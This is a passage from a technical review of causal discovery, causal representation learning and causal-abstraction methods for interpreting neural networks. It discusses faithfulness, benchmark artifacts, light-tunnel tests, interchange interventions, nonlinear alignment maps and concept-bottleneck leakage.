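X₂ = 0.5X₁ + ε₂,
X₃ = −0.3X₁ + 0.6X₂ + ε₃.

Each unit of exercise lowers weight by 0.3 directly. It also raises appetite by 0.5, which raises weight by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The two effects cancel, so exercise and weight are uncorrelated, and the algorithm removes the link between them. Since appetite is still linked to both, step 3 then points both arrows at appetite. The resulting graph has weight causing appetite, which is backwards, and exercise having no effect on weight.

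In a finite sample, near-cancellation causes the same problem as exact cancellation. Researchers usually defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but that argument doesn't rule out near-cancellation. If the direct effect is −0.35 instead of −0.3, exercise and weight have a correlation of about −0.04, and the learner needs about 4,300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

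Uhler and colleagues studied how common such near-violations are. When all three variables have direct links, the correlation between each pair must be clearly different from zero, both overall and with the third variable held fixed, which makes six correlations in total. Each correlation is zero on a surface in the space of possible link strengths, and near-violations fill a layer around each surface. With more variables and links, there are more surfaces and they are more strongly curved, so the layers fill more of the space. The share of near-violations can be large even for ten variables with two neighbours each on average, and even if only correlations below 0.01 count as too small. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 78,000 observations.

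These results apply to the PC algorithm and possibly to other methods that test correlations with some variables held fixed. Methods that score whole graphs rely on different conditions, which are hard to compare with faithfulness.

Background knowledge can remove the problem. As Uhler and colleagues point out, if a learner knows the order in which the variables arise, it can test each possible link directly by holding the earlier variables fixed. In the example, it would test whether exercise is related to weight among people with the same appetite. That correlation is about −0.3, so 87 cases are enough for the usual 80% chance, compared with about 4,300 without the order.

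### Hidden common causes and experiments

Knowing the order does not help if the data omit a common cause. Many algorithms assume causal sufficiency, which means that the data include every common cause of any two measured variables. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes that this assumption inevitably fails in practice, because nobody can measure everything. If the hospital in the heart-failure example had not recorded age, the algorithm would link exercise to heart failure even if exercise had no effect. Some algorithms allow for hidden causes, but they leave more links undecided.

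An experiment avoids this error because it also prevents unrecorded causes from influencing exercise. It can also distinguish between the explanations of the sleep survey. Suppose a treatment reduces stress in a randomly chosen group. If only headaches improve, X → Y → Z is right. If only sleep improves, X ← Y ← Z is right, and if both improve, stress causes both. If the treatment has a correlation of 0.3 with each outcome it affects, a study of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

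This conclusion depends on the treatment changing nothing but stress. A relaxation course that also directly improves sleep would make stress look like a cause of bad sleep even if it isn't.

### Misleading benchmarks

Researchers usually test causal discovery on simulated data, where they know the correct graph because they specified it. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the usual simulations accidentally reveal the graph.

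In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some noise, so variables further down a chain accumulate the noise of those above them. For example, with weights of 1.2 and noise of variance 1, the variances along a chain of three variables are 1, 2.4 and 4.5. Sorting the variables by variance then gives the causal order without any causal reasoning.

Reisach and colleagues measured the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. This share averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in commonly used nonlinear ones, where 0.5 would mean that variance held no information about the causal order. A baseline that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, the leading algorithms of the time. When the researchers rescaled every variable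 to the same variance, both algorithms failed to find even the right equivalence class.

This shortcut rarely works on real data, because a variable's variance depends on its units. Recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres divides its variance by a million but does not change what causes it. Rescaling the variables does not entirely fix the benchmarks, because the simulations also leave a pattern in the correlations, as Reisach and colleagues found.

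Some methods try to determine the direction of every arrow by assuming more about the mechanisms, for instance that effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, or that effects are strictly nonlinear. Such assumptions can make the whole graph identifiable, meaning that enough data of a given kind would single it out. But testing a method on simulated data that satisfies its assumptions cannot show how often those assumptions hold in the real world.

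Physical devices with known causes make a better test. One is a light tunnel, a computer-controlled chamber with a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers and several sensors. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports that a new algorithm made substantially fewer errors than its competitors on eight of the tunnel's variables, using samples of 200 to 800 measurements. Causal discovery from a few hundred real measurements is thus possible to some extent when the system is small and someone has already chosen the variables.

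A larger task on the same device was much harder. In *CausalArena* (2026), an algorithm called GIES, which uses interventions, found 72% of the true links, but only 42% of the links it reported were correct. It made 71 errors, compared with the 57 that would have resulted from reporting no links.

*Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) uses far more data from the tunnel, with 40,000 measurements of ten variables. Normally the computer sets the green light based on the red one, and the blue light based on the green one. In one of the four environments, it sets green independently, which cuts the link from red to green but not the one from green to blue. The algorithm must infer both the graph and which light the computer changed. A network trained on synthetic causal models can also attempt such tasks, and *CDFM* (2026) reports that one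 performed strongly on the tunnel's measurements.

### Why raw data are harder

A picture of a cup contains thousands of pixels but no variable called "height of the cup". Theorists write X = f(Z), where Z stands for the hidden variables, such as the cup's height and brightness, and f is an unknown mixing function that turns them into the picture X. The learner receives only the pictures and has to recover Z. Identifiability here has to allow for harmless differences, such as listing brightness before height or measuring height in inches.

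Other differences are not harmless. Suppose that Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Choose any angle θ and define

W₁ = Z₁ cos θ − Z₂ sin θ,
W₂ = Z₁ sin θ + Z₂ cos θ.

Both W₁ and W₂ have variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and their covariance is cos θ sin θ − sin θ cos θ = 0, so they are also independent standard normal variables. Their points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A model that turns W back into Z and then applies f produces the same pictures with the same frequencies as the true model.

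If Z₁ is the height of the cup and Z₂ its brightness, a rotation of 45 degrees gives two variables, W₁ and W₂, that each mix height and brightness. Raising W₁ alone makes the cup both taller and darker. A learner cannot tell from any number of pictures that height and brightness are the right pair, because the mixed pair explains every picture equally well.

The same problem arises with other continuous variables, because a learner can convert them to bell curves, rotate them and convert them back. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that learning such separated, or "disentangled", variables from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. In their large experimental study, different methods enforced the properties they were designed to enforce,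 but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-separated models without labels.

Causal links between the hidden variables add to the ambiguity. Suppose A causes B, with B = A + noise. A learner could describe the same pictures with two independent variables, A and the noise in B, and report no causal link.

Yes/no variables are easier to tell apart from their mixtures, since a 45-degree mixture of two yes/no variables has three possible values instead of two. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) recovers the exact causal graph of four yes/no variables from simulated pictures of balls on a seesaw. The result is encouraging, but each picture has only 256 black or white pixels.

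### Three kinds of extra information

Researchers have proposed three main ways to resolve the ambiguity, which all give the learner more than a single pile of pictures.

**Interventions.** Suppose a second set of pictures is taken after someone raises the cup's average height and changes nothing else. The round cloud moves along the height axis. This shifts only one variable in the correct description, but both in the description rotated by 45 degrees. A learner can therefore look for the description in which each intervention changes the fewest variables. One way is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart and examine which hidden variables affect its output.

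The guarantees depend on the type of intervention. A "hard" intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a "soft" one changes how the variable depends on them. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) summarizes results for linear settings. One hard intervention on each variable is enough to identify the variables and their causal graph. With one soft intervention on each, the learner can find which variables directly or indirectly cause which others, but it recovers each variable only as a mixture with those causes. For general nonlinear mixing, the usual theorems require two different hard interventions on every variable.

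**Several views.** Recordings from two instruments may depend on some of the same hidden variables. If a camera records the colour of a lamp and the angle of a filter, while a power meter responds only to the lamp, any information the two recordings share must be about the lamp. A learner can keep this shared information and discard the rest. This recovers the shared variables only as a block, without separating them from one another.

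**Time series with known interventions.** The learner observes a system as it changes and receives a record of which variable somebody intervened on at each step. It can then compare the changes with the record, which does not have to include the variable's value.

### The light tunnel test

Most tests of these methods use synthetic data generated to fit the method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used the light tunnel because its physics is simple and they expected the methods to work on it.

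The hidden variables are five inputs that the experimenters control: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers, θ₁ and θ₂. A camera at the far end photographs the light. Pixel brightness rises roughly in proportion to the brightness of the lights until the camera overexposes. The polarizers multiply the brightness by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), so a 60-degree difference lets through a quarter of the light. They also distort the colours slightly when the difference is near 90 degrees. Different inputs always produce different images.

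Gamella and colleagues tested one representative of each approach. They also built a simulator that produces similar images and sensor readings without noise, and ran every method on both kinds of data.

The interventional method received 60,000 images, 10,000 from each of six environments. Each true input was paired with a learned variable, and the score was the average strength of the five correlations, where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.891 on the simulated images but only 0.285 on the real ones. The causal graphs it learned from real images were also poor, averaging 7.6 errors across the ten pairs of variables, compared with 2 on simulated images. Five training runs on the same real data produced very different graphs.

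The simulated and real images look much alike, so Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. The lights flicker 2,000 times a second, and the camera's sensor adds its own errors. The method assumes that the same inputs always produce the same image. It must also detect which hidden variables an intervention changed, and noise makes that statistical task much harder.

The time-series method failed on both kinds of data, even though it received a record of every intervention. On average, the learned variables assigned to an input explained 0.092 of its variation in the real data and 0.120 in the simulated data. The strongest match between an input and a variable assigned to a different input was much higher, at 0.62 in the real data. Gamella and colleagues could not find the exact cause of the failure. They had left out a step that the method's inventors used to choose between trained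 models, because it requires the true values of the inputs, which a real user would not have.

The multiview method did somewhat better. Its four views were the camera images, a group of readings that depend only on the coloured lights, and one angle sensor for each polarizer. It always recovered the inputs that two views shared better than those they did not, and it partly succeeded for the lights. But when one of the views was an angle sensor, the difference was barely noticeable, even though each sensor measures its polarizer's angle almost perfectly and the method only had to find the same angle in the image. Gamella and colleagues checked that the images contain the angle information.

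The researchers programmed the causal links between the inputs themselves, so they caution that the test measures only how well methods recover variables from images and gives little evidence about whether structural causal models suit real systems. They tested one method from each family, favouring those with public code. Small choices, such as network design and data preparation, drastically affected the results. A method that fails on such a simple device is likely to fail on harder systems, but passing does not show that a method will work elsewhere.

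No later method appears to have passed the test. Some newer work uses the tunnel for easier tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026), for instance, predicts the effect of the red light on a sensor from 192 measurements, but it is given named variables instead of images.

### Recovering a robot's joints

A newer interventional method has had more success with a simulated robot arm. In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the angles of six joints from pictures. They photographed each of 10,000 starting poses from two directions, then moved each joint in two different ways while holding the other joints still. This produced 26 pictures per pose, or 260,000 in total. Training used no measured angles, but they then needed 1,000 labelled examples to convert the learned numbers into angles.

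Typical errors ranged from about 7 degrees for the easiest joint to about 27 degrees for the hardest. Acartürk and colleagues compare their method with a supervised one that trained on all the pictures without labels and then learned from some labelled poses. Their method was more accurate on all six joints when the supervised method had about 1,300 labelled poses. With 6,500, the supervised method was more accurate on four joints, and with labels for the whole dataset, its mean squared error was 7 to 31 times lower than theirs.

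Moving one joint and freezing the others is easy in a simulator, but a moving robot rarely behaves this way. Acartürk and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker result, which allows interventions that are soft or affect several variables at once. If the interventions together cover a block of variables and all their causes, and are sufficiently varied, a learner can recover the block as a whole.

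They tested this idea on videos in which one joint moved a lot and the others moved a little, which broke some of the theorem's conditions. The model summarized each frame in 32 numbers and was trained to concentrate the relevant information in six of them. Those six numbers explained 61% of the variation in the joint angles, compared with 23% when the model was trained only to reproduce the pictures. But the six numbers were a single block covering all six joints, so the result does not show that the method can separate the elbow from the wrist.

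### Realistic scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark built from detailed simulations. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos from 24 scenes, including physics experiments, robots and city traffic. Each scene has three to roughly a hundred causal variables, and the simulator records the true value of each one.

They tested four methods and a supervised network trained on the true values, using three image scenes. The separation score is the same average correlation that Gamella and colleagues used for the interventional method. The information score is the share of variation in the true variables that the learned variables, taken together, can predict.

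| Method | Separation | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four unsupervised methods captured most of the information but left the variables mixed together, as in the rotated description of the cup. The theory guarantees only that contrastive learning and the multiview method recover whole blocks of variables, so their low separation scores do not contradict it. But a mixed block is of little use to a reader who wants to inspect or change one variable at a time.

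Separation scores were lower still on two video scenes, where five methods designed for time series scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

Chen and colleagues deliberately used data that did not meet all the methods' assumptions. The sufficient-change method needs at least 2n + 1 environments if n variables differ between them, so ten such variables require 21, but the scenes offered only four camera views. When they generated about 40,000 images of one scene with enough views, the method's separation score clearly improved. When they gave the method the wrong environment labels in another test, its predictions became much worse than always guessing the average. The theory therefore seems to correctly describe what the method needs, but a user with real data may be unable to supply it.

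### The cost in data

An identifiability theorem shows what a learner could recover from unlimited data of the right kind, but not how many examples are enough. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review of the field, lists performance on finite samples and the effect of wrong assumptions among the questions researchers have barely explored.

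The experiments used large datasets. In the light tunnel, the interventional method failed to recover five variables from 60,000 images. The robot method used 260,000 images for six joints. Unlabelled images may be easy to collect, but controlled interventions are often hard to carry out. A laboratory that can move each robot joint separately can usually measure the joint's angle too, so it could train a supervised network instead.

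Locatello and colleagues tested whether better-separated variables reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks, and found that they did not seem to. This weakens one reasonable defense of the small-data claim, which is that a system may need a lot of data to learn the right variables, but only once, and might then need only a few examples for each new task. The study is several years old and tested methods that do not model causal links, so it does not settle the matter for newer methods.

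The other way to need less data is for people to supply the variables and whatever they know about the causal order. In the example of exercise and weight, this reduced the number of cases needed from about 4,300 to 87. But people had to choose exercise, appetite and weight as the variables, which is the step causal representation learning was supposed to automate.

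## Can a readable causal model be found in, or built into, a neural network?

Researchers studying a trained neural network avoid the main difficulty of causal discovery, because they have the network's detailed causal model from the start. Each artificial neuron's activation is a variable, and the weights define how it is computed from earlier activations. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can measure and change these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

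A person cannot understand a network by reading its millions of weights. Researchers therefore look for a short algorithm that is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that corresponding interventions on the two give matching results. Alternatively, they choose an algorithm in advance and train the network to follow it.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a + b + c. A researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and has picked out some neurons that might hold S. The test has three steps:

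1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of the chosen neurons. If the researcher is right, these activations represent S = 9.
3. Run the network on the base input again, but overwrite the chosen neurons with the recorded activations.

If the chosen neurons hold S and the network uses them as the researcher suspects, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If it stays at 6, the chosen neurons made no difference. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention.

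A single successful swap is weak evidence, because a different algorithm can give the same output. With these numbers, a network that first computes b + c would also pass if the chosen neurons held that sum, since 1 + (5 + 6) is 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the output would be 12 if the neurons held a + b and 15 if they held b + c. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does after the same swap. For a question with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%.

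### When no single neuron holds the value

A network may spread S over several neurons that also carry other information. Suppose two neurons have the activations

n₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c,
n₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c,

and later layers combine them to produce S + c. Swapping n₁ from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 5.76. Swapping n₂ gives 15.24, and swapping both gives 15. No choice of neurons gives 12, even though the network does use S.

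The two activations are a rotated version of S and c. A researcher who knows the angle can rotate them back (S = 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂), replace S with 9, leave c at 3 and reapply the original rotation. The network then outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search learns the rotation from data. The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable in the algorithm. A training program runs many swaps and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible, keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures the accuracy on new pairs of inputs. The rotation serves as an alignment map, a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a simpler model.

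One test case is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The solver sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier study of a network that had learned the puzzle from examples. The study found no separate groups of neurons for the two within-pair comparisons, but rotating the network's activation space was enough to reveal both comparisons.

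Constructive abstraction does not cover this case because it needs a separate group of neurons for each variable, and here S and c share the same neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extend the theory with a broader kind of intervention that can turn the old mechanism into any new one, not just fix a value. For example, the new mechanism can compute both activations as before, then shift them so that S becomes 9 and c stays the same. Because such interventions are so general, they single out families that behave like ordinary interventions on separate variables. For instance, changing two different variables must give the same result in either order.

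An abstraction of a network then consists of a reversible translation into new variables, followed by an ordinary grouping of those variables. Geiger and colleagues show that many techniques for studying networks fit this framework, including some developed without reference to causal abstraction. But someone still has to decide which translations to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this choice part of their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations.

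### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Interchange intervention training uses the same swaps to change the network instead of the map. The developer assigns S to particular neurons before training. Training then penalises the network whenever a swap of those neurons fails to produce the algorithm's answer. The network also trains on ordinary examples.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied this method to a task with six objects. The answer is yes if the third and fourth objects match and at least one of the other two pairs, first and second or fifth and sixth, matches as well. Two algorithms always give the same answers:

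- "And-Or-And" checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers yes if either check succeeds.
- "And-Or" checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether at least one outer pair matches, and answers yes if both checks succeed.

They trained one small network to follow each algorithm, and both networks answered more than 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly. They then tested the layer where they had built in the structure, using either the neurons themselves or a rotation. Each network matched its own algorithm perfectly. The network trained on And-Or-And matched And-Or on only about 75% of swaps, and the network trained on And-Or matched And-Or-And on about 65%. So the training worked, and swaps distinguished two algorithms that no test of ordinary answers could.

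*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the method for a different purpose, to produce written explanations for classifiers that take a picture and a text, such as one that decides whether a meme is offensive. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate explainer. A small language model, GPT-2, receives the classifier's internal representation of the input and writes an explanation. Another component condenses the language model's output and passes it to a copy of the classifier's final part, which must produce the same classification as the original. Each training step swaps a random 20% of the neurons in both the original and the copy, and penalises any difference between the resulting outputs.

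Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that, in most cases, adding the causal training made the explainer match the classifier's predictions more closely and improved its faithfulness by their measure. They also prove that the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier if training fully succeeds.

This guarantee is less useful to a reader than it sounds, because it mainly concerns the match between a classifier and a near-identical copy, neither of which is readable. The copy receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the length of the text, rather than the written explanation itself. These scores can carry information about the verdict that the visible words leave out. The language model also learned to write explanations from human examples, which describe why people would give an answer, not why the classifier did.

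### When the translation does the work

Sutter and colleagues ran their experiments to support an objection to the whole approach. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, they prove, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as sentences and digital pictures do.
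- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons to give each variable in the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network answers ordinary questions correctly.

The second condition may look demanding, but they prove that language models with random weights almost certainly satisfy it, if one ignores rounding.

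The addition network roughly illustrates the argument. Since (1, 2, 3) produces activations that no other input produces, a complicated enough function can identify the input from them and compute any property of it, including a + b. The map can therefore put that sum, 3, in a slot labelled S and encode the input in the remaining coordinates.

Suppose we now replace the 3 with the 9 from (4, 5, 6). The slot contains 9 while the other coordinates are still (1, 2, 3), a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate this combination into any activations not already in use, and some pattern of activations makes the network output 12. If the map assigns that pattern to this combination, and a suitable pattern to every other combination, the network passes every test.

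In this construction, the map added 9 and 3, and the network only turned the resulting activations into an answer. Another map could make the same network appear to compute b + c first, also with perfect accuracy.

The theorem covers only networks that already solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose weights were still random. They replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network, whose size they could vary. On the puzzle with two pairs of objects, the most complex of these maps reached over 80% accuracy with random-weight networks in the best of five runs.

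They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm determines whether the giver is the first or second person named, then names the other. With random weights, models of all four sizes matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps. So did nearly every version of the largest model saved during training, including those saved before it could do the task.

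Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The largest model began to answer correctly after about 3,000 training steps. Eight-layer maps worked from the beginning, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only with the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

This pattern suggests that we may learn more about a network from the simplest map that works than from the accuracy. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the linear results are more informative, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

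### Does testing on new inputs help?

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples. In the puzzle with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the first object and does all the comparisons at the end. No map scored much above 50%. Their complex map could not fit the training data when it contained 1.28 million swaps, but when trained on 1,000 swaps it scored over 99% on those same swaps, presumably by memorising them.

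A map that has memorised its training data should fail on unfamiliar inputs, so the obvious reply to the objection is to test the map on such inputs. In the main experiment with language models, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a map for the random model. For the trained model, the complex map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

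This largely addresses the most striking result, the perfect match with random language models, but not the more important question of which algorithm a trained network uses. In the task with six objects, the program generated the objects at random, so every test already used new ones. Yet with a complex map, each network matched both algorithms almost perfectly, including the one its training had not built in. New inputs can show that a map has memorised names, but here they did not show that a map had learned to compute something the network doesn't.

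### Keeping the map simple

A rotation can't create a separate response to every combination of values. In the example with two neurons, it has a single adjustable angle. A few swaps fix that angle, and any further swaps test the hypothesis. A rotation of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 adjustable angles, so the constraint is looser in larger networks, but S must still lie along the same directions for every input.

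Using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear map will miss it. In the puzzle with two pairs, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, while complex maps did almost perfectly in all three. The third layer may still hold the two comparisons in a nonlinear form that only the complex map can read, or the complex map may have made the comparisons itself. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, and this is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper.

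Researchers disagree about how often the assumption of linear encoding holds. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly, and mention work suggesting that language models represent numbers along a helix.

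Linear maps don't remove the problem entirely either. Suppose a network adds all three numbers in one step and holds the total in n₂. Another neuron, n₁, holds a + b, but nothing later in the network uses it. For the input (1, 2, 3), n₁ is 3 and n₂ is 6. A researcher translates these activations into S = n₁ and R = n₂ − n₁, which are both 3. Replacing S with 9 while keeping R at 3 means setting n₂ to 12, so the network outputs 12. The hypothesis passes for every pair of inputs, even though n₁ has no effect on the answer, because the translation changes n₂ whenever the researcher changes S. This translation is a general linear map, and a pure rotation couldn't produce the same result here.

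Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar circuit for the puzzle with two pairs. It computes the final answer directly from the four objects and also records whether the first two match, but doesn't use that record. With a suitable translation, the two-stage algorithm meets the formal definition of an abstraction of this circuit. They ask whether the circuit should count as implementing the algorithm, and suggest that generalisation and prediction are the most useful tests in such cases.

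In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found links of this kind in real language models. Their map was a rotation followed by a free linear change to just two coordinates. In one test, they proposed that a Pythia model follows a nonsensical rule, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). The model doesn't follow this rule, but it represents gender and has a separate direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The map connected the two, so swapping in another subject's gender changed the verb.

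The other test used a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with a "carry the one" variable. If it does, replacing the variable's value in 38 + 25 with its value from a sum that needs no carrying should change the model's answer from 63 to 53. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two directions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems to do most of its carrying elsewhere, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

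This removal test is a useful addition because it checks whether the network needs the variable, whereas swaps check only whether changing it can control the output. In the example with the unused neuron, removing n₁ would leave every answer correct.

Limiting the strength of the map helps less. *Parasite Features* proves that linear maps can create these links whenever inputs cluster tightly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. The proof relies partly on amplifying small differences, so it would block some of these constructions to use only linear maps that cannot amplify, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does. But rotations don't amplify differences either, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for them under stricter conditions.

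*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three other safeguards:

- The abstraction must be constructive.
- The test penalises maps that ignore a real causal influence.
- Researchers intervene on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single changes miss.

The paper states that these measures reduce but do not eliminate the risk of contrived maps. The first measure would rule out the rotated variables that distributed alignment search was designed to find, unless researchers apply it after the rotation.

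### Several explanations, and inputs nobody tested

Even with a sound map, a high score doesn't rule out other explanations. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. Two research teams could therefore each report a perfect score for a different explanation. Either explanation might be enough for predicting the network's answers, but the choice matters more to someone who wants to correct one step, because the two explanations have different steps.

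A wrong hypothesis can also pass when two parts of the input always vary together in the tests. Suppose a network computes 2a + c and ignores b, but a equals b in every tested input. The hypothesis that the network first computes a + b and then adds c will pass every swap, even without a complicated map. For the input (4, 4, 6), for instance, 2a and a + b are both 8. On (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 5, but a + b + c is 6.

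Adding the condition that a equals b would make the explanation's predictions right, but the explanation would still wrongly name b as a cause of the output. This is the cow and pasture problem again, with the researcher as the learner. A single input in which a and b differ would expose the mistake. But for a language model, nobody can list all the features that happen to occur together in a set of test sentences.

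### What each route requires

Both routes start from an algorithm that a person has written down. Distributed alignment search only tests an explanation that the researcher already has in mind. The researcher must also be able to compute the algorithm's answer after every swap, which is easy for sums and for comparing objects. For recognising a cow, somebody would first have to specify the intermediate variables and their effects on the answer, and nobody has done this convincingly.

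Interchange intervention training requires the same knowledge, and the developer must also decide where in the network each variable should go. This avoids much of the uncertainty about the map, because the developer fixes it before training and cannot keep adjusting it until the network appears to pass. The results with six objects support this advantage, at least for small networks and a task with a known solution.

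Neither route has worked from small data in these experiments. Sutter and colleagues used about a million examples to train each small network and 1.28 million swaps to fit each map. A computer can easily generate swaps once the algorithm exists, so needing many swaps is a smaller obstacle than needing the algorithm.

Training with swaps could in principle make a network rely less on spurious features. A developer might assign the animal's shape to certain neurons, then copy those neurons' values from a run on a photograph of a camel in the desert into a run on a photograph of a cow in a pasture. The network should now answer "camel", and training would penalize it if it relied on the pasture and answered wrongly. Each swap would act like a photograph of a camel in a pasture, so a fair test would compare this method with ordinary training on pictures of camels pasted into pastures.

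The experiments described here measured whether networks and explainers matched a given model, not whether accuracy held up when a misleading feature changed. *CAuSE* could not have improved the classifier in this respect because it does not change the classifier's weights. At best, a person could use its explanations to notice a misleading feature, and would then have to retrain the classifier.

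## Would people understand the resulting models?

An explicit model helps people only if they can understand it. For that, its parts must have meanings they recognise, the whole must be small enough to follow, and they must be able to predict what the system will do in a new case.

A model can meet some of these requirements but not others. Ten thousand rules about "fever" and "blood pressure" would each mean something to a doctor, but no doctor could follow the whole set. Most people can predict what a lift will do without knowing anything about its wiring. Someone may read every line of a short formula and still guess its output badly.

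### Variables without names

Causal representation learning doesn't name the variables it finds, even when they are the right ones. Suppose a method returns a variable Z₃, and a user looks at the pictures in which Z₃ is highest. If those pictures all show cows in pastures, Z₃ could stand for cows, grass or a mixture of the two. Naming the variables therefore takes additional data, such as the labelled poses in Acartürk and colleagues' robot experiment.

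A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by starting from the names. One network, g, turns an input x into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second network, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ).

A standard test uses photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with 112 yes/no attributes. If the model wrongly predicts a hooked beak, a birdwatcher can correct that score, and f will recalculate the species. This correction is an intervention on the model, and it shows what the model would predict for a bird with a different beak. It doesn't show that f relies on causes. A bottleneck with the concepts "green background" and "brown patches" could still label every photograph of a pasture as a cow.

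### Information that leaks through the concepts

Users of a bottleneck assume that each score carries information only about its own concept, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using handwritten digits. They trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using pictures that included neither digit, so the right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. Half the digits were odd, so the true concepts would have allowed 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%.

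It could do this because a score is more detailed than a yes or no. For example, the first network might give a 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, but a 0 only a 0.1% chance. The second network can learn to use such differences to tell the digits apart, an effect researchers call leakage.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the concepts covered only the first two. Someone who knows the signs of those two numbers can be sure of the answer only half the time. A predictor given the true signs ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case 87.5% of the time. A bottleneck model with the same two concepts did so 99.9% of the time, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number.

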